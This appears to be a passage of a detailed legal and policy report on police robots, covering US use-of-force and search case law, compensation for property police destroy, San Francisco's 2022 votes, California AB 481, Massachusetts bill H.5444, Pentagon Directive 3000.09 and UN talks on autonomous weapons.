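In 1974 a Memphis police officer shot and killed Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect who was climbing a fence to get away (Marcus, 2016). The officer was fairly sure that the boy was unarmed. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that police may not kill a suspect merely to stop him escaping. They need probable cause, meaning good factual grounds, to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or to other people. They must also warn him where feasible. Many robots have a loudspeaker that police can use to give a warning, so a warning will usually be possible, though police may argue that a suspect who has been warned will shoot the robot.

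*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the Fourth Amendment test to all force during a stop or arrest. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, went into a shop for orange juice and hurried out when he saw the queue. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was riding in, and police injured him while holding him. The Court told judges to ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and with some allowance for split-second decisions. Judges must consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect was an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. Police1 lists further considerations from later cases, including whether officers had less-lethal tools immediately available.

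Some federal courts used to look only at the moment when an officer felt threatened, until the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, unable to see inside, fired two shots, killing Barnes. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the car. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, during which Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, and ruled in his favour.

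The justices unanimously rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule and sent the case back. Judges must consider all the relevant events that led up to the force, which can help either side. The Court gave the example of a driver whom police shot after his car had nearly stopped. His reckless driving over the previous five minutes helped to justify the shooting. The justices did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger, such as Felix's jump onto the car, counts against him.

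*Barnes* matters especially in standoffs involving robots because they can last for hours. Under the old rule, a judge reviewing the Dixmont shooting could have started with Michael Grendell holding a rifle in his yard. Under *Barnes*, the judge would also have to consider that police had just brought down his house with him inside, which could explain why he didn't respond to orders. Courts have not settled whether causing that situation would also count against the police.

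Courts sometimes expect officers to reassess the need for force very quickly. In April 2020 a Los Angeles officer, Toni McBride, fired six shots at Daniel Hernandez, who was walking towards her with a knife. A federal appeals court ruled 6–5 that a jury could find the last two shots excessive, because Hernandez had fallen and McBride had a one-second pause to reassess. The Supreme Court declined to block the lawsuit, according to Police1's *SCOTUS declines to block use of force lawsuit against former LAPD officer*. A commander who watches a robot move down a corridor for two minutes has much longer than McBride did, and will find it hard to argue that there was no time to reassess.

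### Killing from a distance

If an armed man is alone in a warehouse and every officer is behind a concrete wall, he can't hurt anyone unless he comes out or the police go in, so it is hard to identify an immediate danger that would justify killing him with a robot. There may be such a danger if he has a hostage, can fire into nearby houses or says he has planted a bomb. Dallas was closer to these cases because Johnson could still have harmed the officers who had cornered him.

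Police Chief Magazine's *Considering the Remote Use of Force via Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* argues that a remote officer "cannot (reasonably) feel threatened" because they aren't at the scene. This is a good argument against a drone operator who claims self-defence. But *Garner* also covers threats to other people, so an operator who is in no danger could still lawfully use force to protect a hostage or a colleague.

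After Dallas, Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?* quoted the criminologist David Klinger as saying that "the law doesn't discriminate among sorts of delivery systems for deadly force". He reasoned that if an officer could lawfully have shot Johnson, police could lawfully blow him up. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Was using the Dallas robot bomb legal?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh largely agreed, provided that police reasonably believed the danger was imminent and that killing was necessary to prevent it. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that often criticises the police, also agreed that the choice of weapon generally makes no legal difference. A commentary published by the Future of Life Institute compared the command to detonate with a sniper pulling a trigger.

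The ACLU says that lethal force must be a "reasonable last resort", while Police1 says that the Fourth Amendment doesn't require officers to exhaust every reasonable option first. Police1's view is closer to how federal courts have usually applied *Graham*. The courts don't require police to choose the least harmful option, but they can treat an available alternative as evidence that the force was unreasonable.

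Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, questioned whether the old test fits. In remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, she said the law on police force "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats" and asked what would count as reasonable when police are far from the suspect. Turley (2016), another law professor, doubted that a robot gives officers the same view of the situation as being there, which they need to judge the threat.

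Klinger and Joh can both be right, because a judge can apply the same rule to rifles and robots and still reach different results. An officer who meets a gunman in a corridor may have to shoot to save his life. If police send a robot down the same corridor, there may be nobody there in danger. Klinger's comparison therefore works only if an officer would have had good reason to be in the corridor. Otherwise police could justify almost any remote killing of an armed man by imagining an officer next to him.

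Wanebo (2018), in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*, proposed a way to adapt the test. He treats a remotely driven machine as an extension of the officer who controls it and argues that judges defer too much to officers who had time to think. Under his "Dallas test", judges would scrutinize a decision to kill more strictly if the officer had time to consider it and could have used less lethal force. His test would apply equally to a sniper who had watched a window for two hours, which makes it better than a rule only for robots. Police could object that a team that waits would face closer scrutiny than one that rushes in. Judges could largely meet this objection by giving a team credit for the time it spent negotiating.

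*Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* concludes that the Dallas police acted reasonably even under this stricter test. The test is a law student's proposal and doesn't bind any court.

In 1996 a federal jury held Philadelphia liable for a bomb its police had delivered from a distance. In 1985 the police had dropped explosives from a helicopter onto a house occupied by members of MOVE, a radical group, and the resulting fire killed eleven people, five of them children. The jury found that the city had used excessive force and awarded $1.5 million to a survivor and relatives of two of the dead.

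### When a robot enters a home

Police generally need a warrant to enter a home, as the Supreme Court held in *Payton v. New York* (1980). They can violate this rule without entering in person. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), officers pushed a microphone on a spike through a shared wall until it touched a heating duct, and the Court treated this as an intrusion into the house next door. A robot thrown into a home is a much more obvious intrusion, so a court would very probably consider it a search.

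Police can also search a house with a robot that stays outside. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug-sniffing dog onto a man's front porch. The Court held that this was a search, because visitors have implied permission to walk up and knock but not to bring a dog to hunt for evidence. Police who use a robot to bring a telephone to the door are acting more like ordinary visitors than police who drive one round the back and point its camera through the kitchen window.

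In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents on the street aimed a thermal imager at a house. The Court held that this was a search because the device revealed details of the interior and wasn't in general public use. Many robots now have infrared cameras, and an operator who points one at a house from the street may be searching it. The rule may weaken as cheap thermal cameras become more common.

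The most important exception to the warrant requirement for SWAT teams is an emergency. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Court approved a warrantless entry by officers who had seen a fight through a window, because they had an objectively reasonable basis to believe that someone inside was seriously hurt or about to be. Police may also follow a dangerous suspect indoors without a warrant during a continuous chase. In Greensboro, where a man had reportedly shot at an officer and gone back into his house, officers would have had a strong argument that they didn't need to wait for a warrant.

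It is less clear how long such an emergency lasts. In *Fisher v. City of San Jose* (2009), police kept a man armed with rifles surrounded in his flat for more than 12 hours. The full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that police didn't have to get an arrest warrant during the standoff because an emergency existed when they surrounded him. The ruling concerned the arrest, and a robot's search of the rooms could raise separate questions.

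A robot can weaken the case for entering without a warrant by giving police time. If its camera covers the only door and everyone but the suspect has left, officers can often telephone a judge without putting anyone in danger. If it shows a wounded hostage, they can't reasonably wait. Police who send a robot to find an injured woman have a reason to look behind doors and under beds, where she might be, but usually no reason to open drawers. Once the robot shows that she isn't there, the emergency is over and they need another justification for staying. The team in the midwestern standoff that Wipfler described avoided much of this uncertainty by obtaining warrants first.

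### Who pays when police wreck an innocent person's house

The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Ramirez* (1998) that excessive or unnecessary destruction of property during a search can violate the Fourth Amendment, even when the police have a warrant. An owner who accepts that the police behaved reasonably must argue instead that the public should pay for damage done for its benefit. Governments usually reply that the police were using the "police power", the general authority to protect public safety, and not taking property as a government takes land for a road.

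*Lech v. Jackson* (2019) concerned a house that police damaged partly to get a robot inside. In 2015 an armed shoplifting suspect broke into Leo Lech's house in Greenwood Village, Colorado, and held out for 19 hours. Police broke the doors with an armoured vehicle so that a robot could bring him a telephone. They also fired gas into the house and opened up its walls with explosives. The house was left uninhabitable, and the city offered Lech $5,000. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, decided that he had no federal claim to compensation because the officers had acted under the police power. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2020.

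Vicki Baker eventually had more success in Texas. In July 2020 a fugitive held a 15-year-old girl hostage in Baker's house in McKinney, and police used armoured vehicles, gas grenades and explosives. Baker agreed that the officers had done nothing wrong. A jury awarded her $59,656.59, but the Fifth Circuit overturned the federal judgment in 2023. It ruled on narrower grounds than the Tenth Circuit, finding that officers needed to damage the house in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in November 2024. Sotomayor (2024), in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, wrote that the question was important and had divided the appeals courts.

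Baker then returned to court, relying on the Texas Constitution, which requires compensation for property "taken, damaged, or destroyed" for public use. On 22 May 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld an award on that basis in *Baker v. City of McKinney*. The judges followed *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), in which police had destroyed a house while trying to recapture three escaped convicts. The Texas Supreme Court said in that case that innocent owners could be entitled to compensation even if the officers had done nothing wrong.

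In August 2022 an armed fugitive threw Carlos Pena out of his Los Angeles print shop and barricaded himself inside. A SWAT team fired tear gas and pepper spray into the building, searched it after 13 hours and found that the man had gone. The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Reject Police Militarization?* said that the police "may have spent half a day gassing an empty building". A small robot sent in early might have shown that the man was gone, although a fugitive in an attic is easy to miss. Pena put his losses at more than $60,000, and his insurer refused to pay.

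In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles*, Judge Bennett noted that Pena accepted that the police had acted reasonably and lawfully. The trial judge had rejected Pena's claim because the police had validly used the police power. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the result on the narrower ground that officers had destroyed the property while acting reasonably in the "necessary defense of public safety" (quoted in Reason's *Police Destroyed Innocent People's Property—and Left Them With the Bill*, 2026). *9th. Circ. Backs LA In Shop Destroyed In Police Raid* (Capriel, 2025) reports that the majority relied on the historical understanding of the Fifth Amendment. The majority did not decide whether every use of the police power is exempt.

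The Seventh Circuit has gone further, holding that the Fifth Amendment doesn't require compensation for damage from executing a lawful search warrant. In 2022, a SWAT team in South Bend, Indiana, raided Amy Hadley's house because an officer wrongly thought that a suspect was using her internet connection. Hadley said she had lost about $16,000, only part of which her insurer covered. Unlike Pena, whose shop the fugitive had at least been in at the start, she had to bear the cost of a mistake in the investigation.

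The Supreme Court declined on 19 October to hear either appeal, according to its *Order List* (2026). A refusal to hear a case doesn't mean the justices agreed with the ruling, although WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026) reported this one as if they had agreed that South Bend's police weren't liable. Howe made the same point about Baker's appeal in 2024, quoting Sotomayor's statement that the refusal "expresses no view on the merits". The lower courts' rulings stand in their own regions, and Hadley can continue under Indiana's constitution.

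On the same day, Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, commented on a Chicago case about cars seized over parking tickets and urged lower courts to define any police-power exemption "carefully and narrowly", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit*. A month earlier, the Georgia Supreme Court had ruled that a valid use of the police power doesn't automatically defeat an owner's claim, as Inverse Condemnation's *SWAT takings* reports. An innocent owner's chances of compensation therefore depend heavily on the state, and federal courts have so far been much less generous than Texas.

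If the city doesn't have to pay for damage, a commander can breach a wall without considering who will repair it. A rule that cities must pay would give departments a reason to use a robot to look through an existing window before breaching a wall. The rule might also make a commander hesitate to break down a door when somebody behind it is in danger, but this worry seems exaggerated if the money comes from the city's budget and nobody blames the officers.

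### Necessity, proportionality and the planning of an operation

International human rights law sets a stricter standard than *Graham*. Force must be necessary, meaning nothing less harmful would work, and proportionate to the harm police are trying to prevent. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits deadly force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for purposes such as defending someone from unlawful violence. American courts don't apply the convention, but its main case on planning helps in thinking about robots.

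In March 1988 British authorities expected three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to set off a car bomb in Gibraltar. Superiors told special forces soldiers that the suspects had probably parked the bomb already and could detonate it by pressing a button. When the soldiers confronted the suspects in the street, they thought the suspects' movements were attempts to reach a detonator, and they shot all three dead. None of the suspects had a weapon or a detonator, and their parked car contained no bomb. Police later found another car, in Spain, containing explosives meant for the attack.

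In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the soldiers' actions separately from the planning and control of the operation. It found that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reason, that they had to shoot to prevent an explosion, so their actions did not violate the European Convention on Human Rights. But it held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the convention. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had also made too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had presented guesses to the soldiers as near certainties. The soldiers, who were trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead, acted on those guesses.

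The nine dissenting judges thought the majority was relying on hindsight. If the police had arrested the suspects at the border, they might not have had enough evidence to hold them, and the suspects could then have tried again. This objection is serious because officials who must choose between two dangers can look careless afterwards whichever they choose. It is less convincing about the briefing, because telling the soldiers how uncertain the intelligence was would have had little downside.

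A SWAT operation with a robot could go wrong in much the same way. If officers shoot a man because an operator mistook his phone for a gun, each of them may have acted on an honest and reasonable belief. Under *McCann*, a court would still examine the operator's report, the briefing and the decision to send officers in. A court applying *McCann* to the Dallas case would ask whether the police could have waited and whether they had checked for bystanders, such as the two students hiding in the building. *Barnes* also lets American judges consider earlier events, but mainly to decide how a reasonable officer would have understood the final moments. It doesn't establish a duty to plan an operation to avoid killing.

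The European court has also judged the decision to use gas separately from the preparation for its effects. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a sedating gas into a Moscow theatre where armed militants held hundreds of hostages, and well over 100 hostages died. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the court accepted the decision to use the gas but found that the authorities had planned the rescue and medical care badly. The irritant gas that a police robot carries is far less dangerous, but a commander who uses it in a house should still have medical help ready for anyone inside.

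### Points that no court has decided for robots

No American appeals court appears to have ruled on whether police acted lawfully in killing someone with a robot. The Dallas grand jury considered only criminal charges, and the Dixmont case settled.

A judge in such a case would first have to decide whose knowledge counts. *Graham* refers to a reasonable officer on the scene, but the operator and the commander may both be elsewhere and know different things. If the robot's video freezes and only the operator knows, judging the commander's order to detonate by what the commander knew would reward poor communication. Courts already let officers rely on information from colleagues when they make arrests. They could also require officers who rely on information from a robot to ask how clear the picture was.

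Courts also haven't settled whether police who own a robot must use it before sending people in. An officer's decision to enter a dark house could look less reasonable if a working robot was available in the van. But a strict duty could discourage small departments from buying one, and a robot isn't always safer for the person inside. There is no clear rule for an operator who uses a robot's weight to pin someone, as in Lubbock. A judge could readily apply *Graham*, but would want to know how heavy the robot was and whether the operator could tell that the man was in distress.

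Software would make these questions harder. If it wrongly labels a phone as a gun and an officer shoots, a judge might ask whether a reasonable officer would have trusted the label, which would require knowing how often the software is wrong. In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh warns that requiring a human in the loop may mean little if that person can't understand how the machine reached its conclusion. An error rate from realistic tests would help the judge more than an explanation of the algorithm.

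These points could stay undecided for a long time because of qualified immunity, which protects officers from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Judges may dismiss a case on this ground without deciding whether the force was constitutional. The first person injured by a new use of a robot could lose because no earlier case was similar enough, and if the judge left the constitutional question open, the next person could lose for the same reason. Cities don't have this immunity, but a plaintiff generally has to show that a city's policy, its established custom or a decision by a top official caused the violation. That would be easier to show if a police chief had approved the plan than if an operator had acted alone in a few seconds.

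## Laws and policies written for armed and unarmed robots

Courts usually deal with a police robot only after it has hurt somebody, but legislators can set limits in advance. Few had tried when San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, took up the question in 2022. The board had to act because AB 481, the California law that requires the yearly reports described earlier, also requires elected officials to approve each police agency's policy for its military-type equipment.

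### San Francisco's two votes

Supervisor Aaron Peskin first proposed prohibiting police from using robot force against any person. Har and Lauer (2022), in *Police can now legally use killer robots*, report that the police department wanted a looser policy that would let it attach explosives to robots to breach a barricade or disorient a suspect, though it did not want to put guns on them.

On 29 November 2022 the supervisors approved an amended policy by 8 votes to 3. Police could use a robot for deadly force only when lives were at stake and they had either tried other kinds of force and de-escalation or concluded that these wouldn't subdue the suspect. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise it. None of the reported conditions required that officer to look at the robot's video or find out who else was in the building.

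The police chief, William Scott, defended the power as a last resort at a time when "unthinkable mass violence" was becoming more common. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) did not clearly separate force against objects from force against people. A robot might deliver a charge "to breach a structure", but the charge was meant to incapacitate or disorient the person inside. The department classed such a charge as intermediate force, or as a higher type if it killed or seriously injured someone, so a commander deciding whether to call the chief would not yet know which type applied.

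One objection came from Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, who told Har and Lauer that there were often better options than a bomb, which can injure bystanders and damage buildings. Police had cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as an example of when they might need an armed robot. In ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, campaigners argue that a robot would have been neither safe nor effective there. They have a point about speed, since the gunman fired for about ten minutes and the Dallas team needed longer than that just to devise its plan.

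The campaigners also feared that killing would be easier at a distance, and that black and Latino residents would suffer most. Between 2013 and 2021, San Francisco police were 9.7 times as likely to kill a black person as a white person. That disparity is serious, but it doesn't show that robots would widen it, because an officer who is out of danger also has less reason to shoot quickly. The campaigners had a stronger objection to requiring approval from one of three senior ranks, which they called a "perfunctory check" because it left the police to authorise themselves. The requirement would at least have made one identifiable senior officer responsible, which matters if somebody later sues the city.

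A week after the first vote, following protests outside City Hall, the supervisors reversed their decision. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press report, describes a unanimous vote for an equipment policy that now banned using robots for deadly force. The ACLU of Northern California reports an 8-to-3 vote, with five supervisors changing sides. Both could be right if the board split over adding the ban and then voted unanimously for the whole policy. Dean Preston, who had opposed allowing deadly force by robot from the start, said the public hadn't had enough time to comment. Some of his colleagues replied that nothing of substance had changed in a week.

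The supervisors banned deadly robots only "for now" and sent the question back to a committee. They do not appear to have lifted the ban since, and the police department's report for 2025 records robots being used only for searches and training. As the Associated Press described it, the ban covered only deadly force, while Peskin's first proposal covered all force against people. A ban on deadly force can still leave police free to arm robots with less dangerous weapons. Oakland's police, for example, dropped a plan to arm robots with shotguns after a public backlash and chose pepper spray instead.

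### What AB 481 requires

AB 481 requires a police agency to write and publish a policy for each type of listed equipment and get its governing body, such as a city council, to adopt the policy by ordinance at a public meeting. The law itself neither bans nor permits armed robots. An agency needs its governing body's approval before it seeks money for listed equipment, buys or borrows it, or uses it in a new way. Agencies also had to seek approval for equipment they already owned, which is how San Francisco's robots, bought between 2010 and 2017, came before the city's Board of Supervisors.

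The policy must state the equipment's purposes and authorised uses. The elected body may approve it only if no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety, and must review its approval every year using the agency's annual report. Unarmed robots need approval just as armed ones do, which is unusual among the rules for police robots.

The law lets each place decide how strict to be. More than 500 police and sheriff's departments had to seek approval. John Lindsay-Poland of the American Friends Service Committee, who monitored the process, told Har and Lauer that many of the approved policies were vague about armed robots. Some departments might presume they had implicit permission. San Francisco's first draft didn't say how officers would use the robots. The Los Angeles police, by contrast, accepted that they would need authorisation to deploy an armed robot.

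Campaigners who support the law say that elected officials rarely restrict the police unless the public objects. San Francisco supports their view, since the supervisors changed their minds only after their first vote attracted attention. But without a public vote, there would have been no decision to reverse. David Chiu, who wrote the law as a state legislator, said he "certainly didn't contemplate" killer robots while the bill was going through the legislature.

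The law also does not address how much a robot does by itself. It lists unmanned vehicles that are "remotely piloted", so a department could argue that a robot with no pilot falls outside it. That argument would probably fail for any robot that an officer can also drive by hand. A more realistic gap is that a software update could add weapon recognition to a robot the council has already approved, and the inventory would still list the same robot.

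### Massachusetts: testing the text of H.5444

In May 2026 the Massachusetts House of Representatives voted 155 to 1 to make arming a robot a crime. Legislators had filed similar bills in every session since 2017, according to Athol Daily News. Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the floor, spoke mainly of attacks by civilians, such as a Tennessee man's plan to bomb an electricity substation with a drone, but the bill would also severely restrict the police.

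The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* defines a "robotic device" as one that can move or fly and operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both. The same rules would cover an Andros robot driven remotely by a person and a drone that navigates on its own. The bill defines a "weapon" as any device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person", such as firearms, chemical irritants, kinetic impact projectiles and explosive devices.

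Anyone who knowingly made, sold, possessed or operated an armed robot would face at least 18 months in custody. Using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass somebody or physically restrain a person would be a separate offence. The US military, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence contractors would be exempt within limits, and the attorney general could grant waivers for certain testing, education and entertainment.

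Police could have an armed robot to deal with explosives or suspected explosives. They could also use one "for the destruction of property", but only when somebody was in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt. Even then, the text permits only the destruction of property. Athol Daily News describes this more loosely as an exception for imminent threats, which might wrongly suggest that police could use an armed robot against a dangerous person.

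Firing a disruptor at a suspected bomb is plainly lawful under the bill. It is less clear whether a disruptor counts as a weapon, since its makers design it to break up bombs, not to injure people. The drafters seem to have noticed this problem, because the police exceptions mention a "weapon or disrupter technology", while the main ban mentions only a weapon. If a disruptor isn't a weapon, the ban wouldn't stop an officer from using it on a person, as police in Maryland did in 1993. A court might avoid this result by reasoning that the exceptions for disruptors would be pointless unless the ban covered them too.

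The list of weapons includes explosive devices, although a lawyer could argue that a breaching charge, which is made to open a door, isn't designed to hurt anybody. If it counts as a weapon, a robot could carry it only when there is an imminent threat, and only to destroy property. The bombing in Dallas would therefore have been a crime. The one in Dixmont might well have been lawful, because Michael Grendell had been shooting and police said that their target was a wall. The exception doesn't require anyone to confirm that nobody is behind the wall.

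It also does not cover what happens after the wall or door is gone. Har and Lauer report that in April 2020, police in Maine used a small charge to blow the door off a house during another standoff. The man inside came out through the damaged doorway and fired a weapon, and officers shot and killed him. An official report on the incident addressed only the gunfire.

The bill's list also includes irritants such as tear gas. Gas is meant to incapacitate people, so neither police exception would cover it. An operator who released tear gas from a robot, as in Lubbock, would be committing a crime that carries a mandatory sentence. An officer could still fire the same gas through the window from a launcher, because the bill regulates only what robots carry. In some standoffs, police would have to get closer and fire the gas themselves, even though a robot could deliver it more accurately. Supporters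 of the bill might accept this if they think police would use gas more often when no officer has to go near the house.

The ban on physically restraining people applies to police, and the police exceptions cover only possessing and operating armed robots for the permitted purposes. So driving an unarmed robot onto a suspect to hold him down, as in Lubbock, would apparently be illegal, even if he had just fired at officers. Sending a camera robot up the stairs behind an armed man, as in Barnstable, would probably be lawful as long as it didn't block his way.

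The bill also appears to contain a numbering mistake. It lets police train for the uses permitted by "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training clause itself. The drafters presumably meant clauses (i) and (ii), which would include bomb disposal. Read literally, the bill lets bomb squads use an armed robot on a real bomb but gives them no exception for practising with one.

The Massachusetts proposal would require police to get a warrant before sending an armed or disruptor-carrying robot onto private property wherever an officer would need one to enter. This adds little to what the Constitution already requires. Police would also have to file quarterly reports on every use of such a robot, giving the date, target, purpose and legal justification, and the state would publish the information once a year. These reports would be much more informative than the totals in most California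 reports, but they would leave out unarmed robots. San Francisco's seven ThrowBot searches, for example, would not have been reported under these rules. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue, which might be a more practical sanction than prosecution, since prosecutors would have to charge officers they work with.

The bill's later fate is uncertain. On 16 July 2026 it was with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, an analysis by the law firm Mintz, suggested that legislators might add it to a larger economic development bill. The Senate passed its version of that bill on 23 July, but the main measures announced in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development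 Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) were others, such as AI safeguards and housing. The Senate does not seem to have voted on H.5444 itself, so it is safest to treat it as having passed only one chamber.

### Other states and the makers' pledge

California came closer to a similar law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2681, which Mintz says both chambers had passed unanimously. Newsom thought it would prevent some beneficial police uses of robots. Mintz also mentions proposals in New York. Some older state laws apply only to drones, so they don't cover a tracked robot with the same weapon. North Dakota, for example, banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but not less-lethal ones.

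In 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Ghost Robotics, which had exhibited an armed Vision 60, did not sign. The pledge wouldn't cover robots like the Andros, which are built specifically to carry disruptors.

A maker can refuse to sell or service a robot, but it can't easily prevent an owner from adding a weapon. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) quotes Kelly Peterson, a Boston Dynamics lawyer testifying for the bill's Senate companion, who told legislators that people had put machine guns on robot dogs and sold robots with flamethrowers. Boston Dynamics has a commercial reason to want such a law, since an armed robot dog frightens customers whoever made it, and the law would bind competitors that never made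 a voluntary promise not to arm robots. Even so, Peterson's examples show why a voluntary promise isn't enough.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US military rule depends on what the machine does by itself. Under the definitions quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that locks on after launch can qualify. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further input, even if an operator can override it.

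The directive's demand for "appropriate" human judgment covers both kinds. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of human judgment changes with the circumstances. This is reasonable up to a point, because nobody can deliberate over each missile in a salvo. But it gives very little help to an operator who wants to know whether ten seconds and a blurred picture are enough for appropriate judgment.

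Even the category of semi-autonomous weapons is hard to apply. In Just Security's example, a commander approves a drone attack on a formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one or whether a person has to select the targets again.

The directive sets stricter approval rules for autonomous weapons that target people than for some that target only equipment. An autonomous weapon normally needs permission from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before the armed forces field it. The Department of Defense exempts some systems that engage only "materiel", meaning equipment. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack, for instance by shooting down missiles. Another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic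 force against materiel, such as jamming. A weapon that selects people as targets doesn't qualify for either exemption, but senior officials could still approve it.

Materiel can also have people in it. A fast boat heading for a warship is equipment, but someone may be steering it. The wall in Dixmont raised the same difficulty, although in the boat's case the sailors have an approaching attacker to stop.

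The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire. A robot that an operator drives to a target and detonates would very likely fall under this exclusion. The directive probably would not have covered the Dallas killing even if soldiers had carried it out in a war, though other military rules would have applied.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been published by late November, so the January 2023 text seems to remain in force.

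NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting guidance from April 2026 that describes a future move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, people would go from in the loop to on the loop. However, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, as Horowitz pointed out.

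Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a way for people to intervene or take manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. The bill would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Police agencies could usefully copy the register, since their reports leave out near misses.

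Written principles aren't always followed. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office responsible for teaching these principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, which is separate from the principles.

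### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Most police robots differ from the weapons under discussion because they are operated remotely, which can leave decisions about both targets and force to a person.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that directly target humans and on unpredictable ones, with restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position and would also ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not allow exceptions approved by a senior official,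 whereas the Pentagon's directive does.

States have not reached an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2026 their UN expert group adopted a list of possible elements for one, without deciding whether it should be binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of states at 128. Delegations disagreed about human control during the drafting. Reaching Critical Will, which follows the talks for disarmament campaigners, reported that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow for meaningful human control or for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the draft's phrase.

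The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. Russia obstructed stronger limits and the United States didn't support binding ones, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

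Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The new mandate commits states to developing an instrument rather than just continuing discussions. But an agreement in 2028 could still be voluntary, and even a binding one would cover weapons in armed conflict and wouldn't control what a city's police put on a robot.

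### What each rule governs

The rules overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| Rule | Weapon | Target | Degree of autonomy | Person who authorises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2022 (reversed) | Explosives | People, when lives are at stake | Not addressed | One of three senior officers |
| San Francisco, December 2022 | Any used for deadly force | People | Not addressed | Nobody may authorise it |
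| AB 481 | All listed equipment, including unarmed robots | Left to local policy | "Remotely piloted" vehicles | Elected officials approve the policy; police approve each use |
| H.5444, as the House passed it | Main test | Decides the police exceptions | Makes no difference | A judge, where police need a warrant |
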